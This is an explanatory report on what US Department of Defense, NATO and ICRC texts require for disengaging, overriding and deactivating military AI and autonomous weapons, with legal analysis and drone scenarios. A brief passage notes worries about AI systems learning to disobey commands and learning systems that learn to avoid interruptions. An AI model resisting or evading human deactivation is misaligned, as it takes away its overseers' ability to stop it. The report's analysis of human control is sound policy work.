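# Deactivation and override requirements for military AI: what the US, NATO and ICRC texts demand and how far practice meets them

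## What it means to stop a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, where software steers, searches for targets or fires, and in programs that only advise people, for example by proposing targets to a staff officer. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since a September 2025 executive order), NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, have each published texts under which people must be able to intervene when such a system goes wrong and switch it off if necessary. The US and NATO texts apply this requirement to military AI in general under the principle of governability, which means that people must be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate the system. The ICRC applies its demand only to weapons and wants states to make it binding law.

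The documents conflate at least five ways of switching off a system, and a system that permits one may not permit the others.

### Five ways to stop one drone

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles while it looks for a target, then dives on it and destroys itself. The US Army flies the Switchblade 600, built by the American company AeroVironment. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported the maker's figures of about 45 minutes in the air and about 25 miles of range, and quoted a drone expert in an Army brigade who compared it to an anti-tank missile "with a camera and wings".

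To abort is to call off one attack after it has begun and before it takes effect. AeroVironment's product page *Switchblade 600* advertises a "wave-off and recommit" function with which the operator can abort at any time and then attack the same target or a different one. Seapower, a naval magazine, says the function is meant for cases where the operator spots non-combatants too close to the target. Despite the advertised "at any time", there must be a point after which a wave-off is too late, because the command takes some time to reach the drone and the drone needs room to pull out of its dive. An abort also ends only that attack, leaving the drone armed and able to search for another target.

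If the drone carried software that selected vehicles on its own, the operator could override it by replacing the system's decision with a human one while the system keeps running. For example, if the software marked a lorry, the operator could look at the picture, reject the lorry and direct the drone to the armoured vehicle beside it. The operator could instead disengage the drone, which would take it out of its task. It would stop searching, then climb and circle over an empty field with its motor and camera on.

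Deactivating a military AI system means switching off all of it, or one of its functions, so that it cannot act until someone reactivates it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons, requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". The choice of function matters because an operator who deactivates a drone's target-selection software can still fly it by hand, while cutting the motor makes the drone fall with its warhead.

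A weapon that self-neutralises becomes harmless without a command from an operator. A drone could do this with a fuze that goes dead when the battery runs low. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper addressed to states, lists self-neutralisation and self-destruction as fallbacks "where necessary", behind human supervision and timely deactivation. Self-destruction is the cruder method because the explosion can harm people nearby.

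The American directive's long glossary does not define "override", "disengage" or "deactivate". A contractor and a commander could therefore use these words in good faith but expect the system to do different things.

### Who selects the target, and who can still intervene

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

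Public debate mostly uses other terms for these categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" to operator-supervised ones and "human out of the loop" to full autonomy. The same loitering munition could fit any of the three, depending on its software and settings. If it dives only on the truck the operator picked on the screen, the human is in the loop. If it picks the truck itself while an operator watches and can call it off, the human is on the loop. If it picks the truck itself beyond radio range, where the operator can't call it off, the human is out of the loop.

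These categories do not rank weapons by how easily they can be stopped. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target before launch. Some of them lock on only after launch, and their crews rely on tactics to make it likely that the chosen target is the only one the missile's seeker can find. Such a missile has a human in the loop, but there may be no way to call it back. In The War Zone's *Secretive Army Suicide Drone Smashed Mock Air Defenses During Advanced War Games*, by contrast, "man-in-the-loop" means that an operator sees through the drone's camera until impact and can steer it away if bystanders appear.

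The ICRC defines autonomous weapons much as the directive does, but more broadly. Its definition includes mines, which the directive leaves out, along with certain loitering munitions and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Nobody supervises a mine, but according to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. The ICRC also says that most users keep these weapons away from civilians and aim them at targets such as missiles, radars and warships, but it warns that militaries are loosening these limits.

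Software that only advises, such as a program that sorts through drone footage and recommends targets to a human analyst, falls outside both schemes. The ICRC excludes such decision-support tools from the scope of its paper, and the directive applies only to weapon systems. The directive does cover a weapon that cues and prioritises targets for its operator, but it may not cover a separate program that does the same thing. The US and NATO principles still apply, since they concern military AI of any kind. The program itself carries out no attack that could be aborted, but an analyst can override it by rejecting a recommendation, and an administrator can deactivate it. Neither act cancels an order that someone has already given on the basis of a recommendation.

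### From the first sign of trouble to a safe state

Stopping a military AI system takes five steps: someone or something notices the fault, the decision to stop is made, someone gives the command, the system receives it, and the system reaches a safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm.

A case from before military AI shows what stopping an attack can require. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, a pilot attacking an enemy radar noticed after launch that there was a church near the site. He steered the weapon off its target and let it explode in the woods. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) retells the story from a NATO press briefing, so it is the attacker's own account of a success. The pilot saw the church, chose to spare it and redirected the weapon; the guidance still worked; and the warhead could explode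 harmlessly in the woods. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the church might have been hit, and a better stop control would have helped with only one of them.

The whole sequence also has to fit into the intervention window, the time between the first sign of a fault and the point when it is too late to prevent harm. The event that makes a stop necessary may also block the stop command. The Department of Defense directive lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), cyber-attack and degraded communications among the causes of failure. For example, an enemy who jams a drone may use the same transmitter to confuse its navigation and cut off the stop command.

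A weapon system can carry out some of the steps itself. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must terminate it or obtain further input from the operator, so the system has to detect when it cannot meet those limits. Self-neutralisation works without a radio link, but it gives no one the chance to look at the scene and reconsider.

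The last step receives the least attention, perhaps because the obvious way to stop most machines is to turn them off. That is usually right for a ground robot carrying supplies. The halted robot may block a road or fall into enemy hands, but it does no further damage by standing still, and its crew can work out the fault later.

For a missile-defence battery, by contrast, holding fire is not automatically the safe choice. If its software begins to classify friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, leaving it on may kill an aircrew, but switching it off during an attack exposes everyone it protects to the real missiles. It is probably better to stop less of the system, by overriding the false classification or moving the battery from an autonomous mode to one in which an operator must approve each target. But operator approval takes time, and speed is the reason for automating the battery.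 The directive treats defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (too fast, or too many at once) separately, and exempts operator-supervised weapons for the local defence of crewed bases and platforms from its senior review. Its glossary adds that minimising failure does not mean getting risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets".

The safe way to stop a loitering munition changes during its flight. The operator can safely switch it off on the launcher, but over a town, cutting the motor may be the worst option available, and it is better to keep the drone flying and take it somewhere empty.

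### The duty to call off an unlawful attack

One duty to stop, found in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is much older than the AI principles. The ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, an edition of the official text, records that states adopted the treaty on 8 June 1977 and that it came into force on 7 December 1978. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if any of three things "becomes apparent": the target is not military, the target has special protection (a hospital, say), or the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

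Governability, one of the AI principles, applies when a system shows unintended behaviour, while Article 57 applies when an attack turns out to be unlawful, even if the weapon is working perfectly. If a school bus pulls up beside the tank that a drone is attacking, the drone has no fault to detect, but the operator may have to call off the attack. Conversely, a drone that strays over an empty desert has malfunctioned without anyone breaking the law of armed conflict.

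The clause on cancelling an attack does not specify who must act, whereas the neighbouring clause on planning names "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, reads the cancelling clause as binding at every level, and above all on the people carrying out the attack, because they see what the planners could not. As an example involving planners, he cites NATO's strikes on a convoy in Yugoslavia on 14 April 1999. After several strikes, the planners began to doubt that the convoy was military, since Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, learned that civilian vehicles were mixed in with military ones and cancelled the remaining attacks. Quéguiner thinks that they acted properly once they had doubts, but that they should have had those doubts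 before the first strikes.

Other lawyers object that a single tank driver or pilot cannot weigh civilian harm against the advantage of a whole operation. If the plan is to destroy every bridge on a river, attacking one bridge may look pointless to the crew ordered to do it. Quéguiner agrees that proportionality is hard to judge from a cockpit, but argues that the crew still may not simply trust the plan. A driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least suspend fire and ask for confirmation, and having orders is no excuse. This reading seems right to me because the clause exists to deal with plans that turn out to be wrong. States have tried to narrow it, however.

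When it ratified the Protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack falls only on those with the authority and practical possibility to do so. Switzerland at first accepted the duties in that paragraph only for commanders at battalion or group level and above, but later withdrew this reservation. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, although a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet already reproduced the clause's wording.

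The clause obliges people to stop an attack when they learn that it is unlawful, but it does not require weapons that they can recall, and they may be unable to stop a fire-and-forget missile after launch. Article 57's requirement to take feasible precautions in the choice of weapons may fill some of this gap. Quéguiner argues, against most legal opinion, that a force must use the precise weapons it owns where that is practically possible, though it need not buy them. One could extend this argument to recall, so that a force with both kinds of munition would have to use the recallable one near civilians, but this is not a settled rule.

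Autonomy widens the gap. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or exactly when and where, so an unlawful strike may go unrecognised until it is too late to stop. The ICRC still insists that humans make the legal judgement. It concludes that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make throughout the area and period in which it is active, and that they can do this only if they tightly limit where, when and against what they use it.

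### What happens when someone ignores the rule

The demand for an off switch appears in texts of very different force, and the practical test is what follows from a breach.

An ethical principle has the least force. The Secretary of Defense adopted the American AI principles by memorandum in February 2020. An official who disregards such a principle may face criticism or questions from a superior, but the principle itself sets no penalty. It gains force when a stronger text adopts it, as the weapons directive does with the American principles.

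The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons is an order to the department itself, which also enforces it. If the directive requires senior review of a weapon and the weapon fails, the department may not develop or field it. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the department can rewrite the directive, as it did in 2023.

The department cannot rewrite a statute. Officials who ignore one break the law, and Congress can summon them or cut their funds. But the statutes that the Congressional Research Service lists only require the department to inform Congress, and do not oblige anyone to build a weapon that an operator can stop. The department must tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons,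 and notify Congress of waivers.

Quéguiner stresses that the precautions in Article 57 of the Protocol are binding obligations, not mere encouragement to good practice, and that a state party that violates them bears international responsibility. That state answers to other states, but no police force enforces the Protocol.

The ICRC's call for deactivation and self-neutralisation is a recommendation, so a government that ignores it breaks no rule unless existing law already requires the same thing. The Turkish outlet Anews reported in November 2026 that states had extended their expert talks on autonomous weapons through 2028 without deciding whether the result would be legally binding.

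## What the US, NATO and ICRC texts require

Between 2019 and 2026 the ICRC, the Pentagon and its advisers, NATO, and a group of states led by the United States each put into writing that people must be able to stop military AI. The American and NATO clauses are about a sentence long and share most of their vocabulary. They call for a way to switch a system off only when it shows "unintended behaviour". The ICRC's clauses on autonomous weapons require that the user be able to stop the weapon in time, whether or not it has malfunctioned. The difference matters most when a weapon works as designed but its surroundings change.

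### The ICRC's "absolute minimum"

In June 2018 the ICRC held a round table with independent experts on robotics and AI about human control of autonomous machines, drawing mainly on civilian experience. The working paper that followed, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), notes that industry standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for human supervision and for deactivation or a fail-safe. The ICRC submitted the paper in August 2019 to the government experts who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

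The paper calls supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for autonomous weapons. An off switch alone is not enough, because the same sentence adds that the design must allow meaningful and timely human intervention, and that "even that is no panacea".

According to the ICRC, an operator needs knowledge of the situation, enough time to act, and a mechanism for intervening, either a communication link or physical controls. An off switch supplies only the mechanism. Even an operator who has all three may fail to act, because people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement (automation bias) and may feel less responsible for a decision that a machine appears to have made (the "moral buffer").

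The paper also separates reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how well people can tell what it will do in a given situation). A sentry gun might run for years without a fault and still be unpredictable if nobody can say how it will react to a farmer carrying a long tool past it at dusk. The ICRC wants the off switch mainly because even a reliable weapon can be unpredictable.

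### How the Pentagon's advisers argued over the off switch

The first American wording came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The board's *AI Principles* appeared in October 2019 after a 15-month study, as non-binding advice to the Department of Defense. The ICRC had a chance to influence it, since the contents list of the department's *Public Comments* (2019) includes an official ICRC submission.

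Under the board's fifth principle, "governable", military AI systems should be able to detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption" and allow for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" when they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

The draft did not contain the words "human or automated" and required only that systems be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems", without saying who or what would do it. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* reports that some members thought this left too much to chance. According to Defense Daily, computer theorist Danny Hillis argued at the meeting that AI systems can behave in ways their designers find very hard to predict. He wanted the board to state explicitly that a human must be able to deactivate any of the department's AI systems if necessary.

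Hillis did not fully get what he wanted. VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* describes an amendment, agreed at the meeting, that provided for "human disengagement". The published principle says "human or automated", so a system that can only shut itself down would comply. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* gives the likely reason. If people had to be able to step in, the systems would have to run slowly enough for them to do so, which in many cases would defeat the purpose of using AI. The board therefore agreed that an off switch was necessary but accepted that it might be automatic.

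A footnote in the supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* explains why the board did not demand a complete off switch for every system. The armed forces already use non-AI weapons that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and a stricter standard for AI "could constrain the Department". The footnote also concedes that it is not unreasonable to worry about AI systems that learn to disobey commands.

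The comparison with existing weapons is fair for a missile in the last seconds of its flight, but less convincing for a system that stays active for hours. A missile that nobody can recall soon hits something or falls to the ground, and in most cases a person chose its target. A patrol drone or a program that defends a network can keep making new choices for as long as it runs, so the lack of an off switch is a more serious problem.

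The word "escalatory" reflects a fear that two opposing AI systems might react to each other faster than people can follow. The footnote compares this to a "flash crash", the sudden collapse in prices that automated trading can cause. Stock exchanges guard against such crashes with circuit breakers that halt trading, and Brookings reports that the board used these as a model. The military equivalents the board suggested include limits on the type or amount of force a system may use, separation between AI systems, and several layers of authorisation. Each limits how far a mistake can spread before someone switches the system off, though none switches it off itself.

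The supporting document also gives engineering advice that the one-sentence principle leaves out. Designers should catalogue the ways a system might fail, build it so that operators can isolate a failing part, and, "where appropriate", make it safe to interrupt. Safe interruption is harder in a system that keeps learning while it works, because the system also learns from the interruptions. Operators who regularly halt a learning robot on one side of a warehouse, for example, may unintentionally teach it to avoid that side. The Defense Innovation Board cites research showing that some learning systems can reach the best behaviour for their task despite interruptions, but calls the problem "no easy task".

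The board also wanted AI systems to recognise when they are outside the conditions they were designed for, and then to ask an operator for guidance or halt. It considered this less important for mature, low-risk uses. If the full use of a system may lead to unintended harmful outcomes, the board said the department should not use it at all.

### What the Pentagon adopted

The US Department of Defense adopted its version of the AI ethics principles in February 2020. The department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) states that it will design AI capabilities to do the job they are meant for and to detect and avoid "unintended consequences". These capabilities will also have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

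The department removed "human or automated" and "escalatory or other" from the board's wording. It also changed "harm or disruption" to "consequences" and "should" to "will". In its announcement, the department says that the principles are based on the board's recommendations but doesn't explain the changes. Apart from the missing reference to escalation, the deactivation clause is back to the earlier draft, which some board members had found too loose. The department may have meant to undo their amendment, or an editor may have wanted a shorter sentence.

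Dropping "escalatory" probably doesn't narrow the requirement much, because unintended escalation is still unintended behaviour. But it removes the emphasis on escalation, so an engineer who reads the adopted text has no particular reason to test how the system reacts to an opponent's AI.

The other cut leaves open who or what stops the system. Read literally, the sentence gives the ability to disengage or deactivate to "AI capabilities". This could mean software that shuts itself down, software that shuts down other software, or a switch that a person operates. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, did not settle the matter when the principles came out. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* quotes him as saying that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system.

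The board's "or" had already allowed a purely automatic stop, so the department did not remove a guarantee of human control. Neither version includes what Hillis asked for.

### From policy to a call for law

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2021). It had previously left open whether limits should take the form of new law, policy standards or shared practice. It wanted states to prohibit outright autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target human beings. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed a combination of limits, including requirements for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

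This wording contains no trigger. "Timely" is the only time standard in any of the clauses, and the ICRC gives no number of seconds. Its background paper indicates the meaning when it warns of users who would be unable to intervene "in time to prevent adverse humanitarian consequences" and breaches of the law. Timely therefore means before the harm occurs, which could leave a fraction of a second for a gun that shoots down missiles and half an hour for a slow drone far from its target.

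NATO adopted its six principles later in 2021 as part of an AI strategy. Its governability principle repeats the American phrases about unintended consequences and unintended behaviour, but adds that the alliance's AI applications will allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction". NATO covers how its members use AI as well as how they develop it, and applies the principles at the various stages of a system's life, whereas the American clause on deactivation is about "deployed systems".

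NATO makes a more important change to the required response. The American text calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate, while NATO calls for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation". The words "such as" make these two steps examples, so an ally could argue that it complies if operators can narrow the area in which a system works, or take over the decision to fire, even if they cannot switch the system off. This flexibility makes sense for a missile-defence battery that must not shut down during an attack. It also makes the principle hard to breach, because NATO does not say which steps would be too weak.

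In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which other governments can endorse without taking on legal obligations. Its safeguards clause stays close to the American principle in saying that states should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to respond when a system shows unintended behaviour. Like the NATO text, it lists disengaging and deactivating as examples of a response, which makes it looser than the American principle. The declaration extended both the focus on unintended behaviour and NATO's looser wording on the response to states outside the alliance.

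### What the ICRC now asks for

In its October 2025 position paper on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, the ICRC starts its legal reasoning from the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack. It argues that designers must build autonomous weapons so that the user can meet this duty by monitoring the circumstances and, where appropriate, intervening and deactivating the weapon in time. Orders given beforehand are not enough, because the duty continues while the attack is under way.

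If a force can choose between an autonomous weapon that allows rapid deactivation and one that does not, the duty to take precautions may in some circumstances require it to use the one that can be stopped. The paper also supports this point, which Quéguiner's argument about precise weapons only suggests. The ICRC goes further and says the law may require a non-autonomous weapon if one was available and would have let a person intervene before the strike. A commander could not then excuse civilian deaths by saying the system was too fast for anyone to intervene, because choosing that system was part of the mistake.

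For weapons that their users cannot stop, the ICRC requires an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation. The legal part of the paper adds a backup feature that stops the weapon from working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the purpose it was launched for. This fallback predates the 2026 edition (imprint December 2025), which the ICRC describes as the October text with an executive summary and editorial updates. The phrase "where necessary" comes from the summary. The recommendation in the body is more exact, and allows self-destruction or self-neutralisation to replace human intervention only where intervention is "not feasible".

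The ICRC has relaxed its position on deactivation. In 2019 it treated the ability to deactivate a weapon as an absolute minimum. In 2025 it recommended this ability only "to the maximum extent feasible", which allows a weapon that nobody can switch off, provided that the weapon makes itself harmless. The ICRC does not present this as a retreat, and in the same paper it argues for tight limits on everything else about such weapons. But a government that wants to field a munition that operates beyond radio range could cite the 2025 wording in its favour, which it could not have done with the 2019 wording.

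| Text | Systems covered | What triggers the stop | Who or what performs it | Time standard | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, August 2019 | Autonomous weapons | Any circumstances that require it | A human supervisor | Timely | Position put to states |
| Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | All of the department's AI, for combat or not | Unintended escalatory or other behaviour | A human or an automatic mechanism | None | Advice |
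| Department of Defense, February 2020 | All of the department's AI, for combat or not | Unintended behaviour | Not specified | None | Ethical principle adopted as policy |
| ICRC, May 2021 | Autonomous weapons that states do not ban | None named | A human user | Timely | Proposal for binding rules |
| NATO, 2021 | All AI applications in defence | Unintended behaviour | Not specified | None | Political commitment |
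| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI | Unintended behaviour | Not specified | None | Political commitment |
| ICRC, October 2025, reissued 2026 | Autonomous weapons that states do not ban | Any need to cancel or suspend an attack | A human user, or a built-in mechanism where that is not feasible | Timely, as far as feasible | Proposal for binding rules, argued partly from existing law |

### When the weapon works and the situation changes

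Suppose a force launches loitering munitions against a type of utility truck that the enemy uses to carry ammunition. The software looks for the truck's shape and heat. An hour later, the soldiers have abandoned the trucks and families are using them to flee. The munitions find the trucks, match them to the target profile and begin to dive. This case combines two of the ICRC's examples. In one, the enemy stops using a civilian vehicle between launch and strike, and in the other, civilians flee in trucks shaped like military ones.

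The US and NATO clauses on deactivation cover systems that "demonstrate" unintended behaviour, but neither text defines whose intentions count. Attacking families is clearly contrary to what the commander wanted, but it isn't contrary to the design, because the munitions are doing what their engineers built them to do. Even if the commander's intentions count, these munitions show nothing unusual until they dive at the wrong people, when it may be too late to stop them.

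Even the broader reading does not cover the school bus that pulls up beside a tank, because the commander wanted the tank destroyed. The ICRC's wording covers both cases, because it requires that the user be able to step in whenever the attack has to stop.

The US and NATO texts both call for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences before they give the condition for deactivation. That wording covers the unintended deaths of bus passengers, even if the munition worked as designed. The Pentagon's change from "harm or disruption" to "consequences" at least did not narrow this part. But neither text says that avoiding a consequence means being able to stop the system, so a contractor could claim to have met this half of the principle by testing the target-recognition software thoroughly before delivery.

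Defenders of the principles can also reply that governability should be read together with the law, because the principle deals with misbehaving machines and the law covers other cases. NATO's list begins with lawfulness, which commits members to develop and use AI in accordance with international law, including the law of armed conflict. The American list has no such principle, but the Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI-specific principles add to the existing legal framework, which includes the duty to take feasible precautions for civilians. The duty to cancel an unlawful attack does not depend on a malfunction. The ICRC also counts it as customary law, which binds even states that never ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

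This reply is right about what people must do. A NATO operator who sees families in the trucks has to try to stop the attack, and could not defend himself by saying the software was working normally. The reply is weaker on what engineers must build, because the law requires an attacker to do everything *feasible* to cancel the attack, and what is feasible depends on the weapon. If the munition takes no commands after launch, an operator who sees the families on a screen breaks no rule by failing to stop it, though whoever chose that weapon may have broken one. The ICRC argues that existing law governs the design, but admits that states disagree about which design requirements follow from it. That disagreement is one reason it wants a treaty.

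In practice the gap is narrower for some kinds of stop than for others. An operator can use a manual abort button installed for malfunctions just as well when a bus appears. But software that automatically shuts down target selection when two sensors disagree won't protect families in a truck that both sensors identify correctly. Similarly, a monitoring display that shows only the health of the system meets the narrow reading of the principle, but it doesn't show the operator who is in the truck.

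So the wording matters most for fast systems that rely on automatic stops, the systems for which the board added the word "automated". A small addition to the US and NATO principles would fix the problem, using words similar to the ICRC's 2019 phrase about deactivating a system "should circumstances require". This would cover the truck and bus cases without requiring anyone to decide whose intentions count.

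### Why an off switch is only one of the limits

The ICRC's 2021 position sets out four kinds of limit. The first three restrict the types of target; the duration, area and scale of use; and the situations in which a force may use the weapon. Deactivation belongs to the fourth. The ICRC has never suggested that being able to switch a weapon off makes it acceptable. The first three limits work before anything goes wrong, while deactivation works only if somebody notices the problem and reacts in time.

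Restricting an autonomous weapon's targets reduces how often it must be stopped. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, warships and tanks. Such objects are easier to tell apart from civilian ones. They also do not become civilian objects within hours, whereas a truck may. The 2025 paper compares a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine, which is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, with one that searches for utility trucks.

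Limits on time and area reduce the chance that the facts change between launch and strike. They also make supervision possible. One person can watch a gun on a ship's deck for the few minutes it is in automatic mode, but nobody can keep track of 50 munitions searching a whole district for a day. According to the ICRC, militaries currently limit targets, time, space and situations partly to keep "a practical possibility" of intervening and deactivating. Without those limits, an operator may still have a deactivation switch but will have little chance of using it well.

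Keeping civilians away from the area reduces the risk to them even if every other safeguard fails. If the weapon makes a mistake on the high seas, far from shipping lanes, and the operator does not react, a civilian is much less likely to die.

The ICRC developed this approach with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Their June 2020 study, by Vincent Boulanin and three co-authors, set out three groups of control measures for militaries to combine according to the circumstances. The first restricts the weapon, through limits on the type of target and the time and area of operation, and through fail-safes such as deactivation. The second controls the environment, for example by excluding civilians. The third requires that people be able to supervise the weapon and intervene. Stopping the weapon therefore appears in two of the three groups, as a feature of the machine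 and as something a person does, and a weapon can have the feature while no one is in a position to use it.

Such limits make autonomous weapons less useful militarily. The ICRC lists the advantages that supporters claim for these weapons: they react faster than people, deny an area to the enemy without soldiers present, continue an attack when the enemy jams communications, and operate in large numbers with few staff. Each of these advantages makes timely human intervention harder. A commander who accepted all of the ICRC's limits would keep the defensive guns but lose much of what makes newer systems attractive. The ICRC can answer that its limits resemble current practice and so take little away from today's weapons, but this is weak evidence of how they would affect weapons that militaries are developing to go beyond that practice.

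Self-neutralisation, the fallback for weapons that nobody can stop, depends even more heavily on the other limits, because it eventually ends the danger but cannot respond if circumstances change before then. Suppose the munitions that search for trucks have a fuze that goes dead after 40 minutes. The fuze protects a child who finds an unexploded munition the following week, but not a family that drives into view in the twentieth minute, when the munition still works and no one can call it back. Only a narrow choice of target, a short flight or an area without civilians could protect that family.

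States have set deactivation requirements before, for mines. In 1907 they agreed on rules for automatic contact mines at sea, including requirements that the mines become harmless once their users lost control of them. In 1996 they restricted how long landmines could remain active and required fences and monitoring to protect civilians. According to the ICRC, most states soon decided that these limits were not enough for mines that a person sets off, and they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remain lawful, with restrictions. The ICRC now proposes the same division for autonomous weapons. It would ban those that target people, even if their users can reliably switch them off, and place a combination of limits on those that attack objects.

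## How US weapons policy turns the principle into design rules and approvals

The American governability principle is one sentence long and too general for an engineer to design an abort button from. For weapons, the detail is in Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. The directive regulates how a weapon must end an attack, what its operator must be able to see, and which senior officials must approve it. It does not require that operators be able to halt every autonomous weapon after launch.

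The reissue was partly routine. According to the legal site Lawfare, the directive's ten-year term ran out at the end of 2022, and the Pentagon wanted a clearer text rather than a substantially different one. The trade outlet Breaking Defense likewise found no major new limits on autonomous weapons in the revision, which grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a new working group. Both accounts are fair overall, but several small changes in wording affect how a weapon stops.

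### The rules on ending an attack

The most concrete rule is that a weapon must end an engagement, or obtain further input from the operator, if it cannot finish within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. The Department of Defense's 2012 version mentioned only time, and it allowed the weapon to "seek" input before continuing, whereas the current text requires it to "obtain" input. If an enemy jammed a drone that had overrun its time limit, an engineer could have argued under the 2012 wording that the drone complied by sending a request, even if it got no reply. The current text requires the drone to break off the engagement in that case.

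The directive sets no maximum time or area for an engagement. A commander may intend a drone to search for targets across an entire province for two days, and the drone complies as long as it stays within those bounds. Terminating an engagement ends only that attack, so the drone may search for another target if it has time left. The directive does not describe a safe state for the weapon to enter after it terminates an engagement.

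The operator's interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The Department of Defense added in 2023 that designers can make an interface understandable by showing which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. This is useful because an operator who wrongly thinks a drone is waiting for approval has no reason to abort. But the rule on deactivation doesn't specify how quickly or from what distance the procedure must work, or whether it must still work after launch.

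The governability principle leaves open whose intentions count. The directive's glossary partly settles this by defining an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A munition can therefore work exactly as designed and still carry out an unintended engagement, for example by killing a family in a truck. However, the directive uses this definition for the harm that designers and testers must make unlikely, while its deactivation requirement still refers to "unintended behavior".

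Under the 2012 text, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required. Since 2023, they have only had to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The newer wording is more realistic, because no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an inventive enemy, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough.

### The rule on lost communications that disappeared

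The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone heading for a tank the operator had picked could finish the attack after losing its link, but could not select and attack a second tank.

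The 2023 text has no such rule. Dropping it had a limited effect, because the rule was a condition for skipping senior review, and a weapon that failed it could still go to senior officials for approval. Today, a drone designed to pick its own targets when the link fails still needs senior review because it has an autonomous mode, unless a narrow exemption applies.

But designers no longer have an explicit duty to build in the restraint. The test is now whether the department *intends* the weapon to act autonomously. If a bug made a drone start choosing targets after it lost its link, the drone would have breached the 2012 design rule, whereas the 2023 text treats the bug like any other failure that designers should have made unlikely.

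### One drone goes through senior review

Suppose the Army wants a drone, called Thistle, to hunt truck-mounted rocket launchers. An operator draws a ten-by-ten-kilometre box on a map and sets a 90-minute limit. Thistle flies to the box, compares its camera images with stored images of the launcher, and dives at the first match. Its radio works for the first part of the flight but does not reach the box.

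Thistle is an autonomous weapon because the operator chooses only a type of target. The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from senior review, and Thistle belongs to none of them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or platforms against objects such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, an exemption added in 2023
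- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

The Army could avoid the review by changing how it plans to use the drone. If operators are to approve every target, Thistle counts as semi-autonomous, even if its software could handle every other step. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that some weapons are already semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". One apparent example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort.

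While this arrangement lasts, an operator can easily prevent an attack by withholding approval. But it depends on commanders obeying an order not to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption unless senior officials approve. The directive does not require a software lock to enforce that order.

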